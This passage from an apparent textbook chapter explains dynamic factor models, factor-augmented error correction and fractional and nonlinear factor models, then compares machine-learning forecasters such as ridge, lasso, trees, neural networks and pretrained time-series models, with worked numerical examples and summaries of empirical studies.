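A large BVAR keeps every series and shrinks the coefficients. A dynamic factor model (DFM) instead assumes that a few unobserved factors, such as the business cycle, drive most of the series' common movement. The forecaster estimates the factors, forecasts them, and uses those forecasts to predict each series.

### The model

Let $x_{i,t}$ be series $i$ after the forecaster has subtracted its mean and divided by its standard deviation. With $r$ factors in the list $f_t$, the model is

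$$x_{i,t} = \lambda_i' f_t + e_{i,t}, \qquad f_t = A_1 f_{t-1} + \dots + A_p f_{t-p} + u_t$$

The loadings $\lambda_i$ measure how strongly series $i$ responds to each factor, and the error $e_{i,t}$ is the part of the series that the factors do not explain. The factors follow a VAR. With 100 series, three factors and two lags, the model has 300 loadings and 18 lag coefficients. A two-lag VAR in the 100 series would have 20,000 lag coefficients.

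Suppose one factor drives quarterly output growth, employment growth and inflation, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on the standardised series. The factor is now −1.5, and 70 per cent of its value carries over each quarter, so it should be −1.05 next quarter. Standardised output growth should then be 0.9 × −1.05, or about −0.95. Output growth has a mean of 0.6 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so multiplying by 0.7 and adding 0.6 gives a forecast of −0.06 per cent. Employment growth and inflation can be forecast from the same factor, using their own loadings, means and standard deviations.

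| Quarters ahead | Factor | Output growth | Employment growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.05 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| 2 | −0.74 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 4 | −0.36 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Long run | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

These forecasts assume that each series' own error is unpredictable. If the errors persist, the forecaster can add the part expected to carry over. Suppose standardised output growth is −1.0 this quarter, when the factor alone implies −1.35. If 40 per cent of the 0.35 error carries over, it adds 0.14 standard deviations to next quarter's forecast, raising it from −0.06 to 0.04 per cent.

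### Estimating the factors with principal components

The simplest way to estimate a DFM is a method that James Stock and Mark Watson popularised in 2002:

1. Transform each series to make it stationary, then standardise it.
2. Find the weighted sum of the series that has the largest variance, holding the sum of the squared weights fixed. This is the first principal component, and it estimates the first factor.
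3. Find the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and continue until there are $r$ components.
4. Regress the target $h$ periods ahead on today's components and recent values of the target:

$$y_{t+h} = a + b'\hat f_t + c_0 y_t + c_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

Each component's weights are an eigenvector of the series' correlation matrix. The matching eigenvalue, divided by the number of series, is the share of total variance that the component explains. If 100 series all have correlations of 0.3 with one another, the largest eigenvalue is $1 + 99 \times 0.3 = 30.7$. The first component then explains 31 per cent of the variance, and each of the others explains 0.7 per cent. The first component weights all 100 series equally, so most of their separate errors average out.

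The data determine the factors only up to a rotation, because any two linearly independent combinations of two factors fit as well as the factors themselves. As with cointegrating vectors, this makes the factors hard to interpret but does not change the forecasts.

The regression in step 4 forecasts $h$ periods ahead directly, so each horizon needs a separate regression. Alternatively, the forecaster can fit a VAR to the components and iterate it forward. Banerjee, Marcellino and Masten (2010) chose iteration in *Forecasting with Factor-augmented Error Correction Models*, citing earlier evidence that it is often more accurate unless the model is badly misspecified.

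Principal component analysis does not use the variable being forecast. The component that explains most of the variance among 100 series may therefore be a poor predictor of next year's inflation, and a minor one may be better. Ridge regression, a machine-learning method covered later, keeps all the components and shrinks the coefficients on the minor ones most.

### Choosing the number of factors

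Adding a factor always improves the fit, so the forecaster needs a rule for when to stop. The usual one comes from Jushan Bai and Serena Ng, who proposed several criteria in 2002. One of them chooses the number of factors $k$ that minimises

$$\ln V(k) + k\,\frac{N+T}{NT}\,\ln\big(\min(N,T)\big)$$

where $V(k)$ is the average squared error left after fitting $k$ factors to $N$ series with $T$ observations. The penalty depends on both $N$ and $T$ because estimates of the factors improve with more series as well as with more observations.

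With 100 series and 200 observations, the penalty is 0.069 per factor, so each new factor has to remove at least 6.7 per cent of the remaining variance to be worth adding. Suppose the unexplained share falls from 1 to 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.53 as the forecaster adds four factors. The criterion is −0.29, −0.37, −0.39 and −0.36, so the forecaster keeps three factors, where it is lowest. With only 30 observations, the penalty rises to 0.147 per factor, and the same unexplained shares would lead to two factors.

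The number of factors chosen varies with the criterion and the data. Banerjee and colleagues used five for 132 monthly US series, while Hartl's *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Fractional Factor Models* (2020) uses seven for 112 similar series. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of seven or eight for a standard set of quarterly US data.

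A factor that helps describe the whole dataset may not improve a particular forecast. Chernis and colleagues forecast output, employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate one quarter ahead for 1992–2007, and scored the whole predicted distribution. A linear DFM with two factors scored about 4 per cent better than one with four, and one with eight scored 2 per cent worse. It is therefore sensible to treat the Bai-Ng number as an upper limit and to test smaller models out of sample.

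### The Kalman filter and staggered releases

Calculating principal components requires a complete table of data, but official statistics arrive at different times. In early April, a forecaster may have March surveys and February employment figures but no output figure for the first quarter. Forecasters call this uneven end of the data the ragged edge. Nowcasting means estimating the current quarter's growth before the official figure is available.

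The two equations of the DFM are already in state-space form, in which one equation describes how hidden variables evolve and the other how they produce the data. The Kalman filter estimates the hidden factors from such a model one observation at a time. It keeps a current estimate of each factor and the variance of that estimate. For each new observation, it predicts the value, measures the surprise, and moves the factor estimate by a fraction of the surprise. For one factor with estimate $\hat f$ and variance $P$,

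$$\hat f_{\text{new}} = \hat f + K\,(x - \lambda \hat f), \qquad K = \frac{\lambda P}{\lambda^2 P + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1 - K\lambda)P$$

The fraction $K$ is large when the factor is uncertain and the series has little noise of its own.

Suppose that last period's data imply a factor of 0.35 this quarter, with variance 0.61. The first release is a survey with a loading of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.36, and it comes in one standard deviation below its mean. The filter had predicted 0.28, so the surprise is −1.28. With $K = 0.65$, the factor estimate falls by 0.83. An employment figure of −0.2 follows, with a loading of 0.9 and an error variance of 0.19. This is below average but higher than the survey implied, so the estimate rises. The last column uses the output equation from the earlier example.

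| Latest release | Factor estimate | Variance of the estimate | Output growth nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last period's data | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.82% |
| Survey | −0.48 | 0.29 | 0.30% |
| Employment | −0.34 | 0.13 | 0.39% |

If a figure is not yet available, the filter skips that update and the variance stays higher. A quarterly series can enter a monthly model in the same way, as a monthly series with two of every three values missing, provided that its equation accounts for how monthly growth combines into quarterly growth. The filter also shows how much each new figure changed the nowcast. In the example, the survey lowered it by 0.52 percentage points and the employment figure raised it by 0.09.

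These features are a large part of why central banks use DFMs for nowcasting. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (Attolico, 2025) reviews this work and gives the New York Fed's Staff Nowcast as an example of institutional use. According to the review, DFMs compete well with machine learning when one stable common component dominates the data and staggered releases are a central problem. Their advantage is smaller when all the series are released together or when relationships change with the state of the economy.

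The filter requires the loadings, the VAR coefficients and the variances, which the forecaster does not know. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates them along with the factors:

1. Start with principal components and use regressions to get a first set of coefficients.
2. Run the Kalman filter through the sample, then run a smoother backwards so that each period's factor estimate also reflects later data.
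3. Re-estimate the coefficients by regression on these factors, allowing for the uncertainty in them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood of the data stops rising.

The last improvements can be slow. Hartl ran ten rounds of the EM algorithm and then switched to a faster optimiser.

### What the model assumes

Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, set out the conditions under which Stock and Watson proved that principal components recover the factors in large datasets. The factors must be pervasive, meaning that each affects a substantial share of the series even as the forecaster adds more. A shock to oil producers that moves five series out of 200 is not pervasive, and principal components may miss it even if it matters for the target.

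The errors specific to each series can be correlated with one another and over time, but only weakly. If a dataset contains forty price indices with the same measurement quirks, their errors are strongly correlated, and one of the principal components may represent the quirks instead of an economic force. Adding near-duplicates of existing series can therefore make the factors worse.

The method also assumes stable loadings. In the earlier example, the factor lowers the one-quarter inflation forecast by 0.16 points. If the true loading has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, the correct reduction is only 0.05 points, and the model overstates the factor's effect until the forecaster re-estimates the loading on enough new data. Attolico considers the choice and stability of the factors the main weakness of DFMs.

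Finally, the standard method needs stationary series. Researchers usually decide series by series whether to take logs, differences or neither. Hamilton and colleagues point out that this treats similar series very differently. For example, an AR(1) with $\phi = 0.99$ and a random walk look almost the same, yet the usual rules leave the first in levels and difference the second. There is no reason to expect one factor to summarise both the level of the first and the changes in the second.

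### What differencing discards

Differencing a panel of I(1) series discards the gap between each series and the common trends, just as differencing a small VAR discards the gaps between its series. It also adds noise. Suppose a series is the sum of a random-walk factor and an unpredictable error, and the factor's shocks and the error each have variance 1. Each change in the series then contains a factor shock with variance 1 and the difference between two errors, which has variance 2. The error in the differenced data also follows a pattern that no finite number of lags can fully capture. Banerjee and colleagues add that the factors and errors can be strongly correlated in the differenced data, so the forecaster may need many more factors to summarise the same data.

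The loss of information can be large, because common trends imply many cointegrating relations. *Determining the dimension of factor structures in non-stationary large datasets* (2018) explains that if $r$ independent random-walk factors drive $N$ series and all the errors are stationary, the series have $N - r$ cointegrating relations. A hundred series with three common trends therefore have 97 such relations. Johansen's tests already find false relations among ten series and could not recover these 97, but three factors summarise them.

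### Spurious factors in trending data

An alternative is to apply principal components to the levels. This works when the series are cointegrated, but it can also produce factors where none exist. Onatski and Wang (2021) proved in *Spurious Factor Analysis* that a few components account for nearly all the variation in a large panel of unrelated I(1) series.

Principal components can find apparent common factors even in unrelated random walks. Any series observed over a fixed period is a sum of waves, from a half-cycle spanning the whole sample to very short fluctuations, and in a random walk the slowest waves are by far the largest. Unrelated random walks therefore all contain the same few slow waves, with unrelated weights, and principal components pick out these waves. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) gives the eigenvalues for the limiting case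 as $1/(k\pi)^2$ for component $k$. These add up to 1/6, so the first component appears to explain 61 per cent of the variance, the second 15 and the third 7. In the changes of the same series, the first component would explain only about 2 per cent, given 100 series and 400 observations.

The economist Harald Uhlig came across the problem in 2009 when he discussed a study that had extracted factors from 245 quarterly series. He simulated unrelated series that were as persistent as the real ones and extracted factors from them too. The false factors explained such a similar share of the variance that he first suspected a mistake in his code.

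The usual checks do not reliably detect false factors. Onatski and Wang found that standard criteria for the number of factors also select a few factors in such data. Dickey-Fuller tests on the residuals after removing the false factors often reject a unit root, so the factors appear to explain the trends. Their later paper shows that series with roots close to one produce the same effect. They recommend always comparing the results in levels with those in differences. A factor that explains 60 per cent of the variation in the levels and almost none in the changes is probably spurious.

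### Extracting factors from non-stationary panels

Bai and Ng proposed a safer method in 2004. They difference every series, estimate the changes in the factors, and then sum those changes over time to recover the level of each factor. Because the differenced series are stationary, unrelated random walks no longer produce large false components, and the method works even if the errors have unit roots. Matteo Barigozzi and colleagues later kept the loadings from the differenced data but applied them to the detrended levels.

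Hamilton and colleagues avoid choosing between levels and differences. They regress each monthly series on a constant and its twelve values from 24 to 35 months earlier. The residual is a two-year-ahead forecast error, which is stationary for a wide range of trending series, including I(1) and I(2) series. The principal components of these residuals estimate the common cycle. For a random walk, the error is the sum of the last 24 shocks. For an AR(1) with $\phi = 0.99$, it is almost the same sum, with weights that decline from 1 to 0.79, so the method treats the two alike.

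Adding up 24 monthly shocks also reduces the effect of outliers. In one example from Hamilton and colleagues, a tenth of the shocks have a standard deviation five times the usual one. A single month's shock exceeds four standard deviations 1.4 per cent of the time, but the two-year error does so only 0.005 per cent of the time. But two-year errors change slowly, so they can also produce spurious factors in short samples. Hamilton and colleagues find that two-year errors work well with 50 years of data. For shorter samples they suggest errors one year or one month ahead, though one-month errors probably need separate treatment of outliers.

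Their method isolates cycles but does not model trends, which long-range forecasts also need. To model both, a forecaster can estimate factors with unit roots and use them in an error-correction model.

### Factor-augmented error correction

A small VECM includes only the long-run relations among its own few series. A factor-augmented VAR draws on many series but usually works in differences, so it contains no long-run relations at all. The factor-augmented error-correction model (FECM), which Banerjee and Marcellino introduced in 2009, combines the two. The forecaster extracts I(1) factors from the levels of a large dataset and fits a VECM to the factors and the target variables together:

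$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta x_t\\ \Delta f_t\end{pmatrix} = \alpha\beta'\begin{pmatrix}x_{t-1}\\ f_{t-1}\end{pmatrix} + \Gamma_1\begin{pmatrix}\Delta x_{t-1}\\ \Delta f_{t-1}\end{pmatrix} + \dots + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ contains only the target variables. If industrial production is unusually high relative to the common trends in the whole economy, the model can predict a correction even when production is in line with the other target variables. Setting $\alpha$ to zero turns the model into a factor-augmented VAR in differences, and removing the factors turns it into an ordinary VECM.

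Banerjee and colleagues compared forecasts up to 24 months ahead from two versions of the FECM, one with additional stationary factors, against those from an autoregression, an autoregression with factors, a VAR, a factor-augmented VAR and a VECM. The table shows how many combinations of variable and horizon each method forecast with the lowest mean squared error. The simpler models had the lowest error in the remaining cases.

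| Variables | Test period | Combinations | FECM, either version | VECM | Factor-augmented VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four measures of US activity | 1970–1998 | 24 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Four measures of US activity | 1996–2003 | 24 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Four measures of US inflation | 1970–1998 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Four measures of US inflation | 1996–2003 | 24 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| US output, inflation and interest rate | 1970–1998 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
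| US output, inflation and interest rate | 1996–2003 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| German output, inflation and interest rate | 2002–2007 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Three US interest rates | 2000–2007 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Three exchange rates | 2002–2008 | 18 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

The two FECMs performed best in 57 per cent of the combinations, twice the share expected if all seven models were equally good. The results for US activity in 1996–2003 suggest that the levels mattered. Adding factors to a VAR in differences improved 2 of the 24 forecasts, while adding them to a VECM improved 18.

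The FECM was much worse at forecasting US inflation in the same period. Two years ahead, its RMSE for consumer price inflation was 57 per cent higher than the autoregression's, while the plain VECM's was 4 per cent lower. Banerjee and colleagues link this to factors becoming generally less useful in that period. They attribute the weak German results partly to the short sample, which began in 1991.

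Their simulations support the second explanation. They generated 228 months of data, the length of the real sample, from an FECM fitted to US activity. At the estimated adjustment speeds, the FECM's RMSE six months ahead was 13 to 31 per cent lower than that of an autoregression. When they cut the adjustment speeds to a quarter of the estimates, the FECM did no better than the autoregression at most horizons and was slightly worse one month ahead, although it was the true model. With 600 months of data, it was again the most accurate. A forecaster with only thirty annual observations would be in a much weaker position than in any of these experiments.

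Onatski and Wang's objection also applies to the FECM, because it takes its factors from the levels and assumes that all the series' own errors are stationary. In the US data for 1985–2003, four factors explained 96 per cent of the variance. Four components of unrelated random walks would explain about 87 per cent, so the high figure is weak evidence that all four trends are real. The evidence is stronger for the interest rates, where a single factor explained 99 per cent. The FECMs also forecast the interest rates best in every combination.

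### Fractional factor models

All the methods above treat shocks to a series either as permanent or as dying out fairly quickly. Fractional integration allows for cases in between. A series is I($d$) if it becomes stationary after differencing $d$ times, where $d$ need not be a whole number. The effect of a shock after $j$ periods is

$$\psi_j = \frac{j + d - 1}{j}\,\psi_{j-1}, \qquad \psi_0 = 1$$

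With $d = 1$, every $\psi_j$ is one, as in a random walk. With $d = 0.7$, a shock of 1 leaves 0.38 after ten periods and 0.19 after 100. The AR(1) with $\phi = 0.9$ leaves 0.35 after ten periods but almost nothing after 100. The series is stationary when $d < 0.5$.

Hartl built three DFMs on this idea and estimated each twice, once with principal components alone and once with the Kalman filter. The most successful version uses three fractional factors for long-run movements and four stationary factors for short-run movements. An exact Kalman filter for a fractional factor would have to track nearly every past period, so Hartl approximates the factor with a short model of eight coefficients. Another version estimates $d$ for each series, takes the fractional difference, and fits an ordinary DFM.

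Hartl forecast 112 monthly US series for 2000–2016 at horizons of one to twelve months. A fractional model was the most accurate in 73 per cent of the 1,344 combinations of series and horizon. That is only slightly more than the 67 per cent expected if all nine competing specifications were equally good, since six of them were fractional. The errors for individual series are more informative, and the table gives them as RMSE ratios against an autoregression, calculated from Hartl's ratios of mean squared errors.

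| Series and horizon | DFM in ordinary differences | FECM | Fractional and stationary factors, Kalman filter | DFM in fractional differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 3 months | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Unemployment, 3 months | 1.07 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Unemployment, 12 months | 1.48 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
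| Consumer prices, 3 months | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Consumer prices, 12 months | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Federal funds rate, 3 months | 1.14 | 1.63 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months | 1.24 | 1.55 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The first and last columns use the same type of model, estimated with principal components, and differ only in how the series are differenced. Fractional differencing gave lower errors in six of the eight rows, so the usual transformations may well discard useful information. But for bank reserves one month ahead, the DFM in fractional differences had an RMSE more than twice that of the autoregression, while the version with fractional and stationary factors had an RMSE 17 per cent lower than the autoregression. Hartl attributes the difference to long-run relations that differencing removes.

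The clearest gains were for consumer prices. For industrial production and unemployment a year ahead, no model in the table did noticeably better than the autoregression, and the ordinary DFM did much worse. The FECM's poor results for industrial production conflict with those of Banerjee and colleagues, whose test periods ended before the financial crisis. The FECM's advantage for real activity therefore looks less dependable than their study suggested.

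### Nonlinear factor models

A standard DFM assumes that each series responds linearly to the factors. Suppose the model sets the policy interest rate at $3 + 1.5f$ per cent, where $f$ is the factor. In a recession with $f = -4$, the predicted rate would be −3 per cent, well below the level at which central banks usually stop cutting. Researchers have relaxed the linearity assumption by using loadings that drift over time, loadings or dynamics that switch between regimes, squared factors, regression trees and neural networks.

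Chernis and colleagues replace the loadings with an unknown function for each series, $x_{i,t} = g_i(f_t) + e_{i,t}$, while the factors still follow a linear VAR. They place a Gaussian-process prior on each function. This prior makes the function's values similar when the factors are similar, but does not fix its shape, so they can estimate from the data whether the interest rate flattens out near zero. Because the Kalman filter requires linear equations, they instead use a particle method, which simulates many possible paths for the factors and gives more weight to those that fit the data better.

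The study used 105 quarterly US series to forecast output, employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate for 1992–2023. The benchmark was a linear DFM with four factors and stochastic volatility. The best nonlinear model, with only two factors, scored nearly 14 per cent better on the joint distribution of the four variables one quarter ahead and about 6 per cent better two years ahead. Excluding the pandemic, the one-quarter gain was about 9 per cent. Forecasts of the federal funds rate, which spent years near zero, improved most, while employment forecasts one quarter ahead did not improve.

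For 1992–2007, the best nonlinear model beat the benchmark by 1 per cent one quarter ahead, while reducing the linear DFM to two factors improved the score by 4 per cent. Two years ahead, the nonlinear model improved the score by 5 per cent and the two-factor linear DFM by 2 per cent. So at short horizons, most of the benefit of nonlinearity came from periods of crisis or near-zero interest rates. A forecaster whose sample contains neither has little data to estimate nonlinear relationships, and a linear DFM with fewer factors may do as well.

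## How machine-learning methods forecast the same series

Most machine-learning methods learn to predict one number from a list of others and have no built-in notion of time. To use them on a time series, the forecaster first turns the series into a table. Each row contains the values known at some date and, next to them, the later value to predict. Masini, Medeiros and Mendes (2021), in *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting*, write the task as

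$$y_{t+h} = f_h(x_t) + u_{t+h}$$

where $x_t$ contains the inputs known at time $t$, $h$ is the horizon and $f_h$ is an unknown function. If $f_1$ is linear and $x_t$ contains a few lags of every variable, this is one equation of a VAR. Machine-learning methods differ from one another mainly in the functions they allow and in how they avoid fitting noise.

The table of inputs and targets has fewer rows than the series has observations. Thirty years of annual data, with three lags as inputs and a target five years ahead, give only 23 rows. Masini and colleagues assume that the series are stationary, so a forecaster with trending data has to handle the trend separately.

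### Direct and iterated forecasts

A VAR usually forecasts by iteration, feeding each one-period forecast back into its equations. Direct forecasting uses a separate function for each horizon, as in Stock and Watson's factor regression.

Iterating a wrong model compounds its errors. Suppose the true model is $y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + 0.3\,y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$, the series is 10 above its mean, and the forecaster uses only the latest value. In a long sample, the one-period regression has a coefficient of 0.71, so iterating it forecasts 7.1 above the mean one period ahead and 5.1 two periods ahead. A direct regression two periods ahead has a coefficient of 0.66 and forecasts 6.6, the best linear forecast from the latest value alone. If the one-period model is correct, iteration is usually more accurate, because it estimates one set of coefficients from more rows.

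Iteration is harder with nonlinear models. Suppose a model predicts growth of 1 per cent after positive growth and −1 per cent otherwise, with normally distributed shocks whose standard deviation is 1 percentage point. If growth is positive now, the model predicts 1 per cent for the next period, and feeding that prediction back in gives 1 per cent for the period after. But growth has a 16 per cent chance of being negative in the next period, so the correct average forecast two periods ahead is 0.68 per cent. The forecaster can get this right by simulating many paths or by forecasting two periods ahead directly. Iteration also needs a forecast of every input, which is a lot of extra work with 100 predictors.

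### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Penalised regressions keep $f_h$ linear and add a penalty for large coefficients to the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression uses the sum of squared coefficients, $\nu\sum b_i^2$, and the lasso uses the sum of their absolute values, $\nu\sum |b_i|$. The elastic net mixes the two. The table shows their effect on the coefficients of three uncorrelated inputs, each scaled so that its squares sum to one.

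| Least squares | Ridge, $\nu = 0.5$ | Lasso, $\nu = 0.4$ | Elastic net, half of each penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge shrinks all three coefficients by a third and keeps every input. The lasso subtracts 0.2 from each and drops the smallest, so it suits problems where only a few inputs matter. When inputs are highly correlated, the lasso's choice among them can be almost arbitrary. The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso penalty, which makes the result more stable.

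Shrinking coefficients on levels can make forecasts of a trend much worse. Suppose a series rises by 2 a year, from 100 to 158 over 30 years. Least squares fits each value as the previous one plus 2. If a ridge penalty shrinks the coefficient on the previous value from 1 to 0.9, the fitted line still passes through the average input, 128, and the average target, 130, so the forecast for next year is 157. Later forecasts fall towards 148, although the series would reach 178 in ten years if the trend continued.

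Predicting the change in a series is safer than predicting its level. Chen and Wang use the lasso to predict the difference between the future value and the latest one, then add the latest value back. With full shrinkage, the forecast is a random walk, with drift if the constant is not penalized. The lasso therefore shrinks towards much the same forecast as the Minnesota prior does.

### Why ridge and factor forecasts converge

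Ridge regression gives the same estimates as a Bayesian regression whose prior is centred on zero and equally tight for every coefficient. It is also closely related to a factor forecast. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, show this by writing both forecasts as a weighted sum over the principal components of the predictors:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \sum_i w_i\,\hat\alpha_i\,\hat f_{i,T}$$

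Here $\hat f_{i,T}$ is the latest value of component $i$, and $\hat\alpha_i$ is its least-squares coefficient. A forecast from $r$ factors gives the first $r$ components a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. Ridge regression uses

$$w_i = \frac{d_i}{d_i + \nu/T}$$

where $d_i$ is the component's eigenvalue and $T$ is the number of observations. Components with large eigenvalues keep most of their weight, and those with small ones lose most of it.

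When predictors move together, a few eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are much larger than the others. In the earlier example with 100 series and correlations of 0.3, the first eigenvalue is 30.7 and the others are 0.7. The table shows how the ridge weights change as the dataset grows. The penalty starts at five times the number of series and rises in proportion to that number and to $T^{0.75}$, one of the rates for which De Mol and colleagues prove that the forecasts converge.

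| Series and observations | Weight on the first component | Weight on each other component |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 of each | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 of each | 0.95 | 0.004 |

The weights approach one and zero, which are the weights of a one-factor forecast. The calculation ignores sampling error in the eigenvalues.

De Mol and colleagues found the same similarity in 131 monthly US series, which they used to forecast industrial production and inflation a year ahead. Over a wide range of penalties, the ridge forecasts were about as accurate as the factor forecasts and highly correlated with them, most strongly at the penalties that gave the best forecasts. Lasso forecasts from 5 to 25 variables were similar too, because a few well-chosen series can approximate the common factors. But the lasso chose different variables at the start and end of the test period, so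 its selection is weak evidence about which variables matter economically.

Like the factor forecast, ridge regression does poorly when the target depends on a minor component, because it shrinks that component heavily. The lasso can do better if one of the predictors tracks that component closely.

How closely ridge regression and factor forecasts agree depends on the strength of the factors and the length of the sample. *The asymptotic equivalence of ridge and principal component regression with many predictors* (2024) proved that the two methods converge at the same rate when the data have an approximate factor structure. *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings* (Boot and Keijsers, 2025) found that ridge regression can converge more slowly when the factors are weaker and there are many more series than observations. In its tests on US data, the factor forecast beat both ridge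 regression and a related method for only about 10 per cent of variables when there were more observations than series. With three times as many series as observations, it beat both for nearly 40 per cent.

The distinction between econometrics and machine learning is partly a matter of naming. Ridge regression, for example, can appear as a Bayesian regression in one study and as machine learning in another, and its forecasts may be almost the same as a factor model's. Because ridge regression is linear, comparisons that count it as machine learning provide little evidence about whether nonlinear methods help.

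### Trees, random forests and boosting

A regression tree splits the rows of the table in two by whether one input exceeds a threshold. It picks the input and threshold that most reduce the squared error, then splits each part again. The final groups are called leaves, and the forecast for a new row is the average target in its leaf. A tree can therefore find that high interest rates matter only when debt is also high, without anyone specifying that interaction. Each leaf needs enough rows to estimate an average.

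A single tree is unstable because changing a few rows of data can alter the first split and every split below it. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows, with a random subset of the inputs available at each split. Boosting grows small trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds only a fraction of each tree's prediction to the running total.

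A tree cannot forecast a value outside the range of its training targets, because each leaf predicts an average of past targets. Suppose the tree's input is the previous value of the series that rises from 100 to 158, and its top leaf contains the last five targets (150, 152, 154, 156 and 158). The tree forecasts 154 for every future year. If the leaf contained only the last target, the tree would forecast 158.

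| Years ahead | Actual | Ridge on levels | Tree on levels | Either method on changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 157.0 | 154 | 160 |
| 5 | 168 | 153.9 | 154 | 168 |
| 10 | 178 | 151.5 | 154 | 178 |

If a series rises by 2 each year, every training target after differencing is 2, so a tree predicts a rise of 2 each year and the forecaster adds these rises to the latest value. Like a single tree, a random forest cannot predict values outside the range of its training targets, because it averages predictions that lie within that range. A boosted model adds up trees, so with several inputs it can predict somewhat beyond the range, but its forecast also stops changing once the inputs pass the trees' last thresholds.

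Differencing has to match the kind of trend. If the series grows by 3 per cent a year instead, from 100 to 236, its annual changes keep getting larger. A tree that predicts the average of the last five changes forecasts 300 after ten more years, but the true value is 317. Changes in the logarithm of the series are constant, so a tree fitted to them forecasts the true value.

The limit still applies to the changes themselves. If quarterly output has never fallen by more than 2 per cent in the training data, a random forest can't predict a fall of 8 per cent, however extreme the latest inputs are. A linear model can predict such a fall, though the forecast may be poor.

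### Support vector regression

Support vector regression ignores errors smaller than a chosen tolerance and penalises larger ones by the amount they exceed it. With a tolerance of 0.5, an error of 0.3 has no penalty and an error of 2 has a penalty of 1.5, compared with 4 under squared error. Outliers therefore have less influence than in least squares. The method also penalises complicated functions, much as ridge regression penalises large coefficients.

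A kernel, which measures how similar two rows are, makes the method nonlinear. With the common Gaussian kernel, the forecast is

$$\hat y = b + \sum_i a_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the $x_i$ are training rows, the $a_i$ are estimated weights and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If $\ell$ is 10, a training row 10 units away has a similarity of 0.61, and one 30 units away has 0.01. As a trending series moves away from its past values, all the similarities approach zero and the forecast drifts back to the constant $b$. A linear kernel continues the trend but gives up the nonlinearity, so forecasters who want a Gaussian kernel should difference or detrend the series first. They also have to choose the tolerance, the penalty and $\ell$, which is difficult with few observations.

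### Neural networks

A feedforward network with one hidden layer computes several weighted sums of the inputs, passes each through a simple nonlinear function $g$, and adds up the results:

$$\hat y = c + \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j' x + b_j)$$

A neural network without a hidden layer is a linear regression, and deeper networks have several hidden layers. With enough hidden units, a network can approximate any continuous function, so it restricts the shape of the relation very little and needs other means to prevent overfitting. With 130 inputs, as in an example from Chi and colleagues, a single hidden layer of 10 units has 1,321 coefficients, while forty years of monthly data have 480 observations. Forecasters therefore penalise large coefficients, stop the fitting early, or average networks that start from different random values.

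How a network extrapolates a trend depends on its activation function $g$. Chi and colleagues use a function that leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones. With this function, the forecast continues in a straight line beyond the range of the data, at a slope that may depend on only a few observations near the edge of that range. With an S-shaped $g$, the forecast eventually flattens out, as a tree's does.

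A recurrent network reads the series one period at a time and keeps a summary of the past, its state, instead of a fixed number of lags. In the version that Carriero and colleagues use, the state is updated by

$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t)\,x_t$$

This equation resembles the state-space form of a dynamic factor model, except that the coefficients $A$ and $B$ change with the latest inputs and there is no error term. Because the state has a fixed size, the network cannot look up individual past observations and can use only what the state retains of them. Recurrent networks usually need long series or many related ones to learn what to retain.

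Transformers use attention, which calculates a new set of weights on past observations for each forecast, whereas a VAR applies the same coefficients every time. This makes transformers flexible, but they need many coefficients. The small transformer that Chen and Wang fitted to three US series has 2,908, compared with 219 for a VAR with the same 24 months of lags.

### Pretrained forecasters

Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) applied three pretrained forecasting models to New Zealand GDP growth in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*. The series has about 100 quarters, far too few to train a large network from scratch. The models used the history of the series as input but kept their coefficients fixed, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

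Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe a model with 120 million coefficients that works in four steps:

1. It rescales each series using statistics from the series' own history.
2. It cuts the history into patches of consecutive observations and converts each patch into a list of numbers.
3. It alternates between two kinds of attention, one across dates within a series and one across related series at the same date.
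4. It produces a range of quantiles for all future periods at once and converts them back to the original units.

In step 3, the model infers from the supplied history how series such as interest rates and output are related. Few large collections of related series exist, so Ansari and colleagues trained this part on artificial data. They generated single series, then combined them through random linear and nonlinear relations, including randomly drawn VARs. Some of these relations were immediate and others had lags.

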